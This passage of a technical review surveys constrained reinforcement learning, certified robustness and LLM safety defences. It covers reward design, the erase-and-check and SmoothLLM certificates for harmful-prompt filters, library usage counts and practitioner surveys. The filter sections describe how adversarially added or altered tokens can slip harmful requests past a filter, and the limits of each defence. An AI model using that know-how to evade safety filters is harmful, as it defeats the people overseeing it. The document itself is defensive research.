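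Under the product reward, a harmful answer gets zero however helpful it is, but training still maximizes the average. Suppose one policy is always fully helpful but commits a severe violation in 10% of its answers. Its average reward is 0.9, which is higher than the 0.8 for a policy that is always safe and has a helpfulness of 0.8. Training therefore favours the first policy, even though a 5% limit on violations would rule it out.

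In a controlled comparison, reviewers rated 90% of answers safe from the model with the new training and 87% from the model trained to refuse. They also more often found the new model's answers more helpful. GPT-5's answers were safe 90% of the time, compared with 85% for o3. The test prompts concerned illicit behaviour, so these rates do not measure safety in ordinary use.

These documents show the form of OpenAI's rewards up to GPT-5, released in August 2025, but not the full production rules or how the company trains its 2026 models. Evidence about two other companies is second-hand. Dai and colleagues describe Meta's Llama 2 as an example of manually weighted rewards. Yuan and colleagues write that Anthropic reported preferring answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that both follow policy and help more, without explicitly optimizing a combined score. This evidence is not enough to tell whether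 any laboratory now uses a multiplier in production.

### Certifying a harmful-prompt filter

A developer can also put a filter in front of the language model to reject harmful prompts, but someone may try to get a harmful request past the filter by adding text to the request. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) introduces erase-and-check, a procedure that gives a guarantee against such additions. The procedure runs the filter on the prompt and on versions with some tokens (words or pieces of words) removed, and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of them.

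Suppose someone adds 12 tokens to the end of a harmful request. Erase-and-check tests a version with exactly those 12 tokens removed, which is the original request. If the filter flags the original, erase-and-check rejects the longer prompt, whatever the 12 tokens are. The certified accuracy is therefore at least the filter's accuracy on unaltered harmful prompts. That accuracy was 92% on 520 prompts with the language model Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 prompts with DistilBERT, a much smaller network that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task.

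The certificate covers only added tokens. If someone paraphrases the request, removing tokens may not recover the original, so the result depends on whether the filter recognizes the new wording. Kumar and colleagues leave changes to the request itself to future work. The certificate also does not cover the 8% of requests that the Llama 2 filter missed before any tokens were added. Even a filter that classified all 120 prompts correctly could still have a true miss rate of about 2.5%, and those prompts came from the same collection as the filter's training examples. A filter that reads only prompts also cannot prevent the harm in SafeTask, because every request there is innocent.

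The number of checks depends on where the extra tokens may be. For a prompt of 100 tokens, it grows as follows:

| Additions covered | Checks |
|---|---|
| Up to 20 tokens at the end | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens in any positions | 166,751 |
| Up to 20 tokens in any positions | about 7 × 10²⁰ |

The third figure is 1 + 100 + 4,950 + 161,700, the number of ways to remove none, one, two or three tokens. At a millisecond each, the checks in the first row take 0.02 seconds and those in the third take nearly three minutes. A document of 10,000 tokens would need about 167 billion checks for the same protection against three added tokens. Kumar and colleagues used much shorter prompts, averaging about 14 tokens. With DistilBERT, protecting against two added tokens in any positions took 0.32 seconds per prompt, and protecting against six took 28 seconds.

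More checks also mean more chances to reject a harmless prompt by mistake. When the procedure removed up to 20 final tokens, it accepted 97% of harmless prompts with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. When it removed blocks from anywhere in the prompt, Llama 2's accuracy fell faster than DistilBERT's, probably because DistilBERT's training included shortened versions of harmless prompts.

### Cheaper versions without the certificate

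Kumar and colleagues write that many applications may not need certified guarantees, and that a faster procedure may suit them better. They offer three, all using DistilBERT. RandEC checks a random sample of the shortened prompts. GreedyEC repeatedly removes the token whose removal most increases the filter's "harmful" score. GradEC uses the filter's gradients to choose which tokens to remove.

RandEC, GreedyEC and GradEC all give up the guarantee because they may never test the original request. If RandEC checks 30% of the versions and the filter flags only one of them, RandEC has a 30% chance of finding that version. But in tests with up to 20 added tokens, it detected more than 90% of harmful prompts, presumably because the filter also flagged versions close to the original. GreedyEC detected more than 94% after nine rounds, and GradEC 76% after 100.

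The RandEC test covered only additions at the end of a prompt, where the full procedure needs just 21 checks and sampling saves the least. GreedyEC could save far more, since nine rounds on a 100-token prompt take 864 checks regardless of where the extra tokens are. The test prompts all came from one automated attack that targeted only the filter, so the detection rates may not hold against someone who targets the approximations directly.

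### Smoothing for text

Randomized smoothing, which certifies image classifiers by a vote over noisy copies, does not transfer directly to text. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) points out that Gaussian noise is not well defined for tokens. Removing tokens can replace adding noise, but Kumar and colleagues prove that a majority vote over versions with up to 20 final tokens removed could certify against at most 10 added tokens. Erase-and-check covers all 20 because it treats a prompt as harmful if any version is flagged. It can use this stricter rule because users have little reason to disguise a harmless prompt as a harmful one.

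SmoothLLM instead changes random characters in several copies of the prompt, runs the language model on each and follows the majority. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives its certificate. If each of N copies leads to a safe answer with probability α, the defence succeeds with probability

Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N − t), summed over every t from N/2 to N

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, this is 99.4% if α is 0.8 but only 37% if α is 0.4. The certificate derives α from an assumption that an attack always fails once at least k of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds and assumes instead that the attack then fails with high probability, based on measurements of known attacks. A new attack could behave differently, whereas the theorem for images needs no assumption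 about how an attack works.

Computation is also an obstacle for models that take both images and text. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) calls the usual number of noisy samples impractical for large models and studies how using fewer affects the certificates. If a model takes two seconds to answer, 100,000 samples would take one machine more than two days.

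## What benchmarks and open-source libraries show about use

Companies disclose little about how they train their systems, so the most direct public evidence of what people use comes from open-source software. The Python Package Index (PyPI) records downloads of software packages. GitHub, where programmers share code, lets users star projects. Benchmark papers list the algorithms researchers consider worth comparing.

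By these measures, few people use constrained or certified methods compared with ordinary reinforcement learning and attack software. It is much harder to tell from the counts why, or which constrained method people choose when a library offers several.

### Reinforcement learning libraries

Stable-Baselines3 is a popular collection of standard algorithms such as PPO, but it has no method for limiting cost. *GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, lists it with Tianshou and RLlib among nine general libraries that support no safe algorithms. A companion package, SB3-Contrib, adds newer algorithms. helmholtz.software's *Stable-Baselines3* page names five of them, none with a cost limit. One of the five, Maskable PPO, never picks an action that the user has marked as invalid. A shield could supply those marks, but the user would have to build it.

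The specialized projects have far fewer users:

| Project | Safe methods included | Status or version | GitHub stars | Downloads in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable-Baselines3 | none | 2.9.0a2, April 2026 | 8,051 (April 2025) | 1.6 million (mid-2026) |
| Safety Gym | none, environments only | archived | 591 (March 2026) | no count |
| Safety starter agents | CPO and multiplier methods | archived | 435 (December 2025) | no count |
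| Safety-Gymnasium | none, environments only | 1.0.0 | 571 (July 2026) | 2,746 (mid-2026) |
| OmniSafe | 16 on-policy methods, including CPO | 0.5.0 | 1,100 (July 2026) | 1,239 (2026) |
| SafePO | several | not listed | 415 (July 2026) | no count |

The download counts come from pepy.tech's *stable-baselines3*, *safety-gymnasium* and *omnisafe* pages. The star counts come from Ecosyste.ms' *stable-baselines3* page, SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents* page, a copy of OpenAI's Safety Gym page, and PKU-Alignment, the Peking University team behind the last three projects.

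Stable-Baselines3 had about 1,300 times as many monthly downloads as OmniSafe. Automated systems make many of these downloads, but they are unlikely to explain such a large gap. Even if 99% of Stable-Baselines3's downloads were automated and none of OmniSafe's were, Stable-Baselines3 would still have about 13 times as many non-automated downloads.

The 1,300-to-1 ratio doesn't show how often people reject constrained methods, because most uses of reinforcement learning have no safety limit to enforce. For example, Ecosyste.ms' *Package Usage* page lists an introductory course and an investment project among the code that depends on Stable-Baselines3. Measuring the rejection rate would require counting only the projects that need a limit, and no package index records which ones do.

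Because general libraries lack constrained methods, some approaches are easier to use than others. A Stable-Baselines3 user can subtract a fixed penalty from the reward by changing a few lines in the environment, without changing the learning algorithm. A multiplier takes slightly more work because the program must also adjust the penalty as it observes costs. CPO needs a second network to estimate costs and a different policy update, so the user would have to write a new algorithm or move to another library.

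### CPO and multipliers in the same library

CPO is still a common baseline. Zhao and colleagues count three safe methods in Safety Gym's code, four in Bullet-Safety-Gym, five in SafeRL-Kit and eight in their own library. All of these except SafeRL-Kit include CPO, as does OmniSafe. A lack of code therefore cannot explain why someone would choose a multiplier over CPO. But researchers often include a method in a comparison because they expect to beat it, so CPO's frequent use as a baseline is weak evidence that practitioners use it.

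The original starter code is a useful case because one team implemented both CPO and the multiplier methods and released them together. In the same announcement, OpenAI reported that the multiplier methods were "surprisingly better than CPO". Anyone who downloaded the code could use either approach and had a published reason to choose a multiplier method.

OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* documentation provides a later comparison, with 10 million training steps and a cost limit of 25. In six velocity tasks, robots had to run without going too fast. In eight navigation tasks, similar to Safety Gym's, they had to reach goals or press buttons while avoiding hazards. The table shows the number of tasks in which the average cost was within the limit, and the average cost and reward over the navigation tasks.

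| Algorithm | Velocity tasks within limit | Navigation tasks within limit | Navigation cost | Navigation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO without a constraint | 0 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 182 | 27.9 |
| CPO | 6 of 6 | 0 of 8 | 40 | 7.8 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 2 of 8 | 29 | 8.0 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 5 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 33 | 4.6 |
| TRPO with a PID multiplier | 6 of 6 | 4 of 8 | 24 | 6.5 |
| TRPO with early termination | 6 of 6 | 8 of 8 | 24 | 10.2 |

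On the navigation tasks, CPO's average cost exceeded the limit by 60% and TRPO-Lagrangian's by 15%, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned slightly more reward. This agrees with the 2019 result that the multiplier methods were safer, but the difference is smaller. On the velocity tasks, CPO stayed within the limit every time, while the two ordinary multiplier methods each exceeded it once. Safety is therefore little reason to avoid CPO on tasks of this kind. Results also varied widely between runs. On one navigation task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost averaged 48 with a standard deviation of 103.

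Early termination, in the last row, ends an episode when the agent breaks its constraint. It was the only method in the table to stay within the limit on all 14 tasks, and it had the highest average navigation reward of the constrained methods. On five navigation tasks its cost was exactly 25.00 with no variation, which suggests that the episodes stopped when the robot reached the limit. The result therefore depends on being able to stop at any moment, which a warehouse robot might be able to do but a drone in flight could not.

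On measured results alone, early termination would be a strong candidate for a standard method on tasks that can end early, but GUARD does not include it. OmniSafe's instructions for viewing a trained agent use PPO-Lagrangian as the example, and the *Get Started* guide for FSRL, another safe reinforcement learning library, trains a PPO-Lagrangian agent with default settings. A newcomer who copies either example is using a Lagrange multiplier before having compared any methods.

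### The same algorithm in different libraries

Implementation details can affect results as much as the choice of algorithm. OmniSafe compares its versions of unconstrained algorithms with those in Tianshou and Stable-Baselines3. On the simulated ant, PPO scored 4,296 in OmniSafe, 2,607 in Tianshou and 1,781 in Stable-Baselines3. On the simulated swimmer, TRPO scored 105 in OmniSafe, 37 in Tianshou and 259 in Stable-Baselines3, which is seven times the Tianshou score.

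These differences come from implementation choices, such as how the code scales observations, how large the network is and when an update stops. Comparing CPO in one library with a multiplier method in another is therefore risky. On the swimmer task, a researcher could credit the constraint method with a sevenfold improvement that came from these implementation choices.

Zhao and colleagues avoided this by building every algorithm in GUARD on TRPO, with the same network and training procedure. This makes the comparison of safety components fairer, but the results may not carry over to PPO, which many practitioners use. GUARD also leaves out every method that requires a model of the environment, because such methods rest on more assumptions. This excludes shields computed from a model, which have the strongest guarantee for every step of training. It does include Safety Layer, which has no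 such guarantee.

### Attack software and verifiers

The Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), which IBM started and the Linux Foundation now hosts, is the most popular of the robustness projects. Foolbox and Torchattacks also run attacks such as PGD. The other projects compute bounds, verify networks or train them to be verifiable.

| Project | Purpose | Latest release | GitHub stars | Monthly downloads |
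|---|---|---|---|---|
| ART | attacks and defences, some certification | July 2025 | 6,010 (June 2026) | 27,716 (mid-2026) |
| Foolbox | attacks | more than two years ago | no count | 5,660 (2025 or earlier) |
| Torchattacks | attacks | October 2023 | 1,918 (January 2025) | 3,904 (May 2024) |
| auto_LiRPA | bounds, including CROWN | not listed | 325 (September 2025) | no count |
| α,β-CROWN | complete verification | not listed | 268 (March 2025) | not on PyPI |
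| CTRAIN | nine certified training methods | October 2026 | no count | no count |

The ART figures come from pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page and releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page. The Torchattacks figures come from RepositoryStats' *Harry24k / adversarial-attacks-pytorch*, DepScope's *torchattacks* and Ecosyste.ms' *torchattacks* pages. The Foolbox count comes from code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* page. The star counts for the two verification projects come from Ecosyste.ms' *auto_LiRPA* and RepositoryStats' *Verified-Intelligence / alpha-beta-CROWN* pages.

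In early 2025, Torchattacks had about seven times as many GitHub stars as α,β-CROWN. ART had about 19 times as many, based on the 5,200 stars listed on ClickHouse's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox* page in May 2025. Attack software is better known, even though α,β-CROWN had won the yearly verification competition four times in a row.

ART's lead is an imperfect comparison of interest in attacks and proofs, because ART does far more than test image classifiers. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox website, ART has 39 attack modules and 29 defence modules, and works with images, tables, audio and video. Some of its attacks tamper with training data or steal a model. It also supports certification, so some of its downloads may come from people who want proofs. Torchattacks has a narrower purpose, so its sevenfold lead is better evidence that more people are interested in attacks than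 in verification.

GitHub stars also don't count indirect use. The verifier α,β-CROWN, its competitor NeuralSAT, and CTRAIN all compute bounds with auto_LiRPA. Their users rely on auto_LiRPA but may never visit its GitHub page.

### What the counts leave out

Automated testing inflates download counts because many projects install all the software they depend on whenever a programmer changes the code. One project that installed OmniSafe for tests 50 times a day would add 1,500 downloads a month, more than OmniSafe's current total. Mirrors, which keep copies of PyPI, add more downloads by fetching every version of every package. According to PyPI Stats, they cause a jump in the count when a new version comes out.

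OmniSafe's download figures appear to include automated downloads. In one three-month period, six of its less popular versions, including two unfinished test releases, were each downloaded between 58 and 77 times. Few people would deliberately install an outdated test release, so software that downloads every version probably accounts for most of these downloads.

Even for one package, download counts vary by source and date. PyPI Stats' *stable-baselines3* page gives 1.0 million downloads in 30 days, while pepy.tech gives 1.6 million. The PyPI Stats page lists an earlier version of the package, so the two figures probably cover different months. Stable-Baselines3 had 102,593 monthly downloads in May 2024 and 440,966 in April 2025. The number of users is unlikely to have grown 16-fold in two years, so automated downloads may account for much of the increase.

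Stars accumulate long after a project has stopped changing, because users rarely remove them. Safety Gym had 460 stars in February 2024, ten months after the last change recorded on Ecosyste.ms' *openai/safety-gym* page, and 591 in March 2026. The 131 new stars don't show that anyone ran it, since they might come from people who wanted to find the project again or had read about it in a paper.

Neither measure separates research from deployment. A company that trains a delivery robot might download a library once, copy it to an internal server and change it there, so thousands of later training runs would leave no public record. That company counts the same as a student who follows a tutorial and then deletes the package.

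Engineers can also use α,β-CROWN through MATLAB, a commercial program that many of them use. MathWorks offers a package that connects the two and demonstrates it on aircraft collision-avoidance networks. An engineer who verifies a controller this way doesn't add to PyPI's download counts and has no reason to visit the verifier's GitHub page. Such users are more likely than most to need a proof, so public counts may understate the use of verification where it matters most.

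Download counts also cover a whole library, so they don't show whether someone installed OmniSafe to use CPO or PPO-Lagrangian. The only way to find out would be to look at the code or papers that users later publish, which again leaves out private projects.

### Maintenance

If an abandoned library stops working on new computers, its methods may fall out of use however good they are. This nearly happened to Safety Gym. It depends on an October 2019 version of mujoco-py, which connects it to the physics simulator, according to the Safety-Gymnasium documentation reproduced on Ecosyste.ms. Safety-Gymnasium works with newer versions of the simulator, so researchers could keep using similar tasks without maintaining old software. CPO and the multiplier methods remained available after the move because OmniSafe includes them.

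In robustness, the better-maintained projects are not the most popular. The attack library Torchattacks went from 1,715 stars in May 2024 to 1,918 in January 2025, although nobody had changed its code for most of that time. The verifier α,β-CROWN had 268 stars in March 2025 and had been updated about a month earlier. A lack of maintenance can't explain the verifier's lower count. Attack code may need less upkeep, since a PGD attack takes a few dozen lines and works on almost any network, while a verifier must support each new type of layer.

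Certified training lacked a shared library for years. Repeating older experiments took too much computation, according to Mao and colleagues, so researchers relied on published numbers. A badly tuned method could therefore keep a poor reputation from one paper to the next.

On TinyImageNet at 1/255, the published certified accuracy was 17.9% for CROWN-IBP and 20.5% for SABR. After Mao and colleagues tuned both methods in the same code, CROWN-IBP reached 22.1% and SABR 21.0%. A researcher who trusted the published figures would have chosen SABR, the newer method, over CROWN-IBP, even though SABR did slightly worse under equal conditions.

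Benchmarks can also go out of date. Mao and colleagues note that the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 was 51% in a 2023 benchmark, while later methods exceeded 62%. Anyone still relying on the older benchmark would have underestimated certified training by at least 11 points.

### Metrics

The choice of metric can reverse the ranking of the same networks. In Mao and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 2/255, PGD training beats MTL-IBP on accuracy under attack, which RobustBench uses to rank models, but loses on certified accuracy, the main metric in papers on certified training. Researchers in the two fields can therefore choose different methods even when both rely on their measurements.

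In reinforcement learning, OmniSafe's main table lists only the reward and cost after training, whereas Safety Gym had also measured the average cost over the whole training run. Without that measure, an agent that caused 10,000 unsafe steps while learning can score the same as one that caused none, if their final policies are equally good. The scores therefore don't reflect a shield's protection during training.

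The choice of tasks in a benchmark can also favour a method. CPO looks like a safe choice on OmniSafe's six velocity tasks but a poor one on its eight navigation tasks. If the field had adopted the velocity tasks as its standard in 2019, the case for replacing CPO with a multiplier would have been much weaker.

### Defaults or better performance?

The available data don't show whether practitioners choose multiplier methods over CPO out of habit or because they work better. Tutorials introduce newcomers to PPO-Lagrangian, which also scores better than CPO on safety in navigation tasks, so either reason could explain why they choose it. The velocity tasks would provide a better test, because CPO is at least as safe there. If researchers who study only such tasks still preferred multipliers, familiarity, simpler code or faster updates would be more likely reasons than safety.

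The gap in use between constrained methods and ordinary reinforcement learning is just as hard to interpret. Stable-Baselines3 might lack constrained methods because few users ask for them, or their absence might be keeping demand low. Adding a multiplier method to SB3-Contrib could help settle this. If the number of projects with cost limits then rose quickly, that would suggest the missing code had been an obstacle.

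In certified training, the default method now clearly differs from the best one. RWTH Aachen University's *CTRAIN* library offers nine certified training methods through the same interface. The first example on its page trains a CIFAR-10 network with IBP at 2/255, where IBP scored eight points below MTL-IBP in Mao and colleagues' benchmark. A user can switch to MTL-IBP by changing little more than the method's name, so neither missing code nor extra programming would prevent the switch.

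CTRAIN's developers also provide 145 trained networks that a complete verifier has already checked, so users can download one instead of training their own. The networks are on Hugging Face's *Pareto-front models for Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms* page. Version 1.0.0 of the library came out on 29 October 2026, too recently for its effects to appear in published work. If researchers using CTRAIN in later papers choose IBP at 2/255 more often than its accuracy warrants, the first example in the library's instructions would be a likely cause.

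## Reasons practitioners give, and fields that still pay for guarantees

Download counts show what people install but not why. Since 2020, several research groups have asked engineers and security staff about attacks on machine learning. Few respondents use reinforcement learning, so their answers help explain practitioners' choices about certified robustness much more than the choice between Constrained Policy Optimization and a Lagrange multiplier.

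### What organizations said about attacks

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) describes interviews conducted for Microsoft with a developer and a security specialist at each of 28 organizations. Eighteen of the organizations had more than 1,000 employees, and 22 worked in fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity. All 28 considered the security of their AI important to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Twenty-two of the 25 that gave a usable answer said they did not secure their machine learning systems.

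The interviewers also asked which attack would hurt each organization most. Ten chose poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data. Two chose adversarial examples, the small input changes that certified training guards against. None chose physical adversarial examples, such as an altered road sign, perhaps because none of these organizations made cars or drones. One security analyst said that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic" next to phishing and malware.

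Many of these people had little basis for judging the risk, since only five of the 28 organizations had a working knowledge of the subject. Many security analysts assumed that popular libraries such as PyTorch already resisted such attacks, and some organizations expected their suppliers to handle them. Ten organizations rented their models from services such as Google's Cloud AI. Customers who rent a model usually cannot retrain it or see its weights, so they can use neither certified training nor exact verification.

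One engineer did ask for something close to a guarantee. The engineer did not expect any system to be immune to attack, but wanted to know a system's expected performance under attack, how it might fail and what the worst outcome would be. Certified accuracy gives some of the information about performance under attack. It doesn't help determine the worst outcome, which depends on what the rest of the system does with a wrong answer.

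### "Not our problem"

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 practitioners, about nine of whom used reinforcement learning. They described each attack in two sentences, without naming it, and asked people to explain in their own words why it was or wasn't relevant to them. The written replies about changes to a model's input were almost evenly divided, with 54 arguing that the attack was relevant and 49 that it was not. The most common reasons for dismissing it were:

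| Reason | Replies |
|---|---|
| Outsiders cannot reach the data | 11 |
| The attack does not apply to this use | 10 |
| Nobody would have a motive | 7 |
| Some defence is already in place | 4 |
| The attack is hard to carry out | 3 |

One person who worked with podcasts pointed out that an attacker would have to corrupt the copies held by several distributors. The list doesn't include expense, but the question was about attacks, not defences, so people had little reason to mention it.

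The same survey offers a better test of whether defences require too many resources. Grosse and colleagues counted how many of seven protective measures, such as documentation or an incident response plan, each organization had. If labour were the main obstacle, large companies should have more measures because they have more staff to spare, but company size had no significant effect. Organizations had more measures if they had already experienced an attack, thought one likely, or had used AI for longer. A sample of this size could miss a small effect, and a written incident plan takes far less work than certified training. Still, the result suggests that companies begin to protect their models when they see a threat, rather than when they have the resources.

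Although 17% of participants reported that someone had got around their AI systems, only five described a clear attack on machine learning. Three of these cases involved altered inputs. Two of those were recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, and the people who reported them doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

### What outsiders can reach

The claim that outsiders have no access is easier to check than a claim about motives. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, asked 271 practitioners what third parties could see and do. Only 4.1% gave outsiders both the model and a way to submit inputs. An attacker needs both to run PGD directly on the deployed network. A larger share, 34.6%, let outsiders submit inputs.

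Attackers who cannot see the model usually have to query it many times. Eight of the published attacks in the comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of participants set their query limit in that range. About 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, and about as many set no limit. Square Attack, which can make 5,000 attempts on a single image, would therefore fail against many of these systems but could run in full against others.

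A certificate holds even against an attacker who knows every weight. Most of these companies don't face such an attacker, so this is more protection than they need. But a certificate also protects against outsiders who can only submit inputs, and roughly a third of the participants do face them. The survey did not count employees and clients as third parties, so the real exposure may be greater.

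Some security researchers doubt that attackers use gradients. Giovanni Apruzzese and colleagues from industry and academia summed up this view as "Real attackers don't compute gradients". *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that they could not identify anyone who had used gradients to attack a real system. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding for software that detects intruders on computer networks, and adds that most defences against gradient attacks are expensive and bring little benefit there. That judgment favours the paper's own proposal to use no dedicated defence, and it relies on a finding published by mid-2023. Attackers may have changed their methods since.

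The argument about gradients is also weaker against certificates than against adversarial training. A certificate covers every change within the threat model, however the attacker found it, including the crude, untargeted changes that *A No-Defense Defense* considers most practical. People who attack network traffic, however, pad packets, delay them or insert dummy ones, rather than making small changes to a fixed list of numbers. An extra packet changes the length of the input. *CertTA* (2025) aims to certify traffic classifiers against these changes, which suggests that researchers can fix some mismatches between threat models and real attacks.

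### "Too expensive"

Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) questioned 12 professionals for *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, the most recent and smallest of the surveys. They recruited some of the participants at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity. About two-thirds of participants expected security practices to affect a model's accuracy more than its speed or overall performance. Among non-technical factors, participants rated ethics highest, then convenience, and money last.

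If these 12 people are typical, practitioners worry about worse predictions rather than about paying more for computing. That worry is justified for certified training. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a company that chose De Palma's certified network over an ordinary one would accept roughly 36 more mistakes per 100 images to prevent an attack that may never come. However, the survey question covered all security practices, and some of them, such as restricting access to the model, don't affect accuracy.

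People who say "too expensive" and people who say "not our problem" may have made the same calculation. Grosse and colleagues note in their 2023 survey that a company will pay for a defence only if it costs less than the expected damage from the attack. Suppose an attack would cost a company $1 million and the defence costs $50,000 a year. If the chance of an attack is one in 1,000 each year, the expected annual loss is $1,000, so the defence costs more than it could save. If the chance is one in ten, the expected loss is $100,000 and the defence is worth buying, provided it works.

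### Can a certificate attach to an attacked image?

Researchers disagree about whether the defence works. Cullen and colleagues argue that a certificate may give users little security, because it shows only that the answer stays the same for similar images, not that the answer is right or that nobody has tampered with the image. Their extreme example is a classifier that ignores its input and returns one fixed label 75% of the time. With two labels and smoothing noise of 0.5, every image would receive a certified radius of about 0.34.

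Mangal and colleagues defend certification as a way to end the cycle in which new attacks break each new defence. They consider robustness to small input changes a minimum requirement for using a model where security matters. They think a network without this robustness probably relies on features that people would consider irrelevant, for example by using the tennis balls in a picture to recognize dogs.

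Certification can stop an attacker who alters image files from making a car misread road signs. Suppose the car's system certifies an answer only when no change of up to 8/255 per pixel would alter it, and the car ignores uncertified answers as it drives. If an attacker changes a photograph of a stop sign by at most 8/255 per pixel, the original is within that same distance of the altered version. Any answer certified for the altered photograph must therefore also be the network's answer for the original, so it can be wrong only if the network would have misread the original too.

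An attacker who stays within the limit therefore cannot cause a certified mistake, but may still be able to make the system abstain. That could matter just as much if the car then fails to stop.

Suppose the attacker instead puts a large sticker on the sign. Many pixels change by far more than 8/255, and the network classifies the sign as a speed limit. If it would give the same wrong answer for all similar photographs, the system correctly certifies that answer, and the car drives on. Cullen and colleagues are right about this case. The same can happen when the network misclassifies a clean photograph, with no attacker involved, or when the system accepts certificates with a radius smaller than the attacker's change.

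Certified accuracy, the usual measure in research papers, does not show how often this happens. Suppose the network reads 80 of 100 signs correctly, and the verifier certifies 60 of the correct answers and five of the wrong ones. The certified accuracy is 60%, but the car acts on 65 certified answers, about 8% of which are wrong. Researchers can exclude the five mistakes by using the correct labels, which the car does not have. A buyer would also need to know the error rate among certified answers.

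Mangal and colleagues also point to formal analyses of camera-guided systems in which a more robust network made the whole system provably safer. An engineer who wants to prove that the car will stop in time must assume something about how often and how badly the camera errs. A certificate can support part of that assumption even if nobody attacks the car.

Cullen and colleagues also reject the argument that some protection is better than none. They worry that users who hear the word "guarantee" will neglect other precautions, which would turn certification into "security theater", but they report no experiment that tests this. Interviews by Kumar and colleagues at Microsoft give the worry some support, because many analysts trusted machine learning libraries to be secure without any certificate.

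Showing the certificates to outsiders creates a further risk. An attacker can use small certified radii to identify images near a decision boundary, and large ones to avoid pointless searches. Cullen and colleagues therefore recommend that only trusted people see the certificates.

### Small networks with fixed rules

The objections are much weaker when the proof covers a whole range of situations instead of only inputs close to one photograph. Aircraft collision avoidance is the best-known example. Researchers built 45 small networks to give turn advice for ACAS Xu, a system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five numbers that describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, and scores five possible instructions. One of the ten properties to prove is that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Four properties apply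 to all 45 networks and the other six apply to one network each, which makes 186 problems.

A proof of such a property covers every combination of inputs in the range the property describes, so nobody has to ask whether a given input is close to a test image. The rule itself defines the correct answer, so a certified answer can be wrong only if the rule is wrong.

Having only five inputs also makes the search much easier. If a verifier divides each input's range into ten parts, it has 100,000 boxes to check. Dividing the range of each of the 3,072 inputs in a CIFAR-10 image the same way would give 10³⁰⁷² boxes. The table compares several kinds of networks from the 2026 verification competition, with figures from Ladner and colleagues.

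| Task | Inputs | Weights per network | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stability of controllers | 6 | 275 | 80 |
| Safety certificates for control | 2–6 | 1,000–4,000 | 12 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 13,000 | 186 |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 4,000 | 1,080 |
| Power grid control | 22–402 | 4,000–680,000 | 69 |
| Predicting when parts will wear out | 400–800 | 60,000–262,000 | 62 |
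| TinyImageNet photographs | 9,408 | 3.6 million | 200 |

The safety certificates for control are learned barrier functions. To show that they keep a system safe throughout a bounded set of states, the verifier needs equations for how the system moves. The researchers who supplied these problems built those equations into the networks, so an ordinary verifier can check everything at once. Nobody could do the same for the road-sign camera, because no equation describes every photograph of a stop sign.

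Power grids have similarly hard limits. Their operators have to choose generator settings that meet demand at low cost while keeping voltages and line currents within bounds. Solving the equations for these settings takes time, so researchers train neural networks to predict good ones. Engineers know the limits and the physics, so they can state in advance what the network must never do. These networks have up to 402 inputs, so a verifier cannot simply divide up the input range as it can for aircraft.

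All of these are research problems, and an entry in a competition does not show that an aircraft flies with the network or that a grid operator relies on it. The sponsors give a better idea of who wants the proofs enough to pay for them. MathWorks and a company called SafeIntelligence paid for the competition's computing, and the US Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency supported the organizers' research.

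### Regulators and standards

Companies in some industries must produce evidence of safety whether or not they expect an attack. According to *Formal-Method-Guided Vibe Coding* (2026), DO-178C for aircraft, ISO 26262 for road vehicles and IEC 61508 for industrial equipment all require traceable evidence that software behaves correctly. A company without a proof or some accepted substitute cannot certify its product and loses the whole market, however unlikely an accident may be.

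Tests, reviews and records of how engineers met each requirement can all count as evidence, so it need not include a mathematical proof about a neural network. Regulators are still working out what role proofs should play. In April 2023, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) and the manufacturer Collins Aerospace published a joint technical report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*. The report signals EASA's interest in formal methods, but it does not oblige other manufacturers to use them. Collins also has networks in the verification competition, including the ones that predict wear.

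The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a 2021 technical report, surveys ways to assess it, and Part 2, a 2023 standard, describes how to use formal methods to do so. Part 2 gives engineers an agreed method to follow, which answers some of Cullen and colleagues' complaint about missing criteria. But an ISO standard is voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a customer requires it, so Part 2 does not create demand on its own.

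Regulated industries also need proofs about the program that runs, but most verifiers analyse an idealized network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) states that existing network verifiers cannot rule out faults in the software. It supplies 912 test problems written in C, with networks of up to 170,000 weights, to test how well general software verifiers can rule out such faults. The aircraft networks are within that size, but a typical image classifier is larger.

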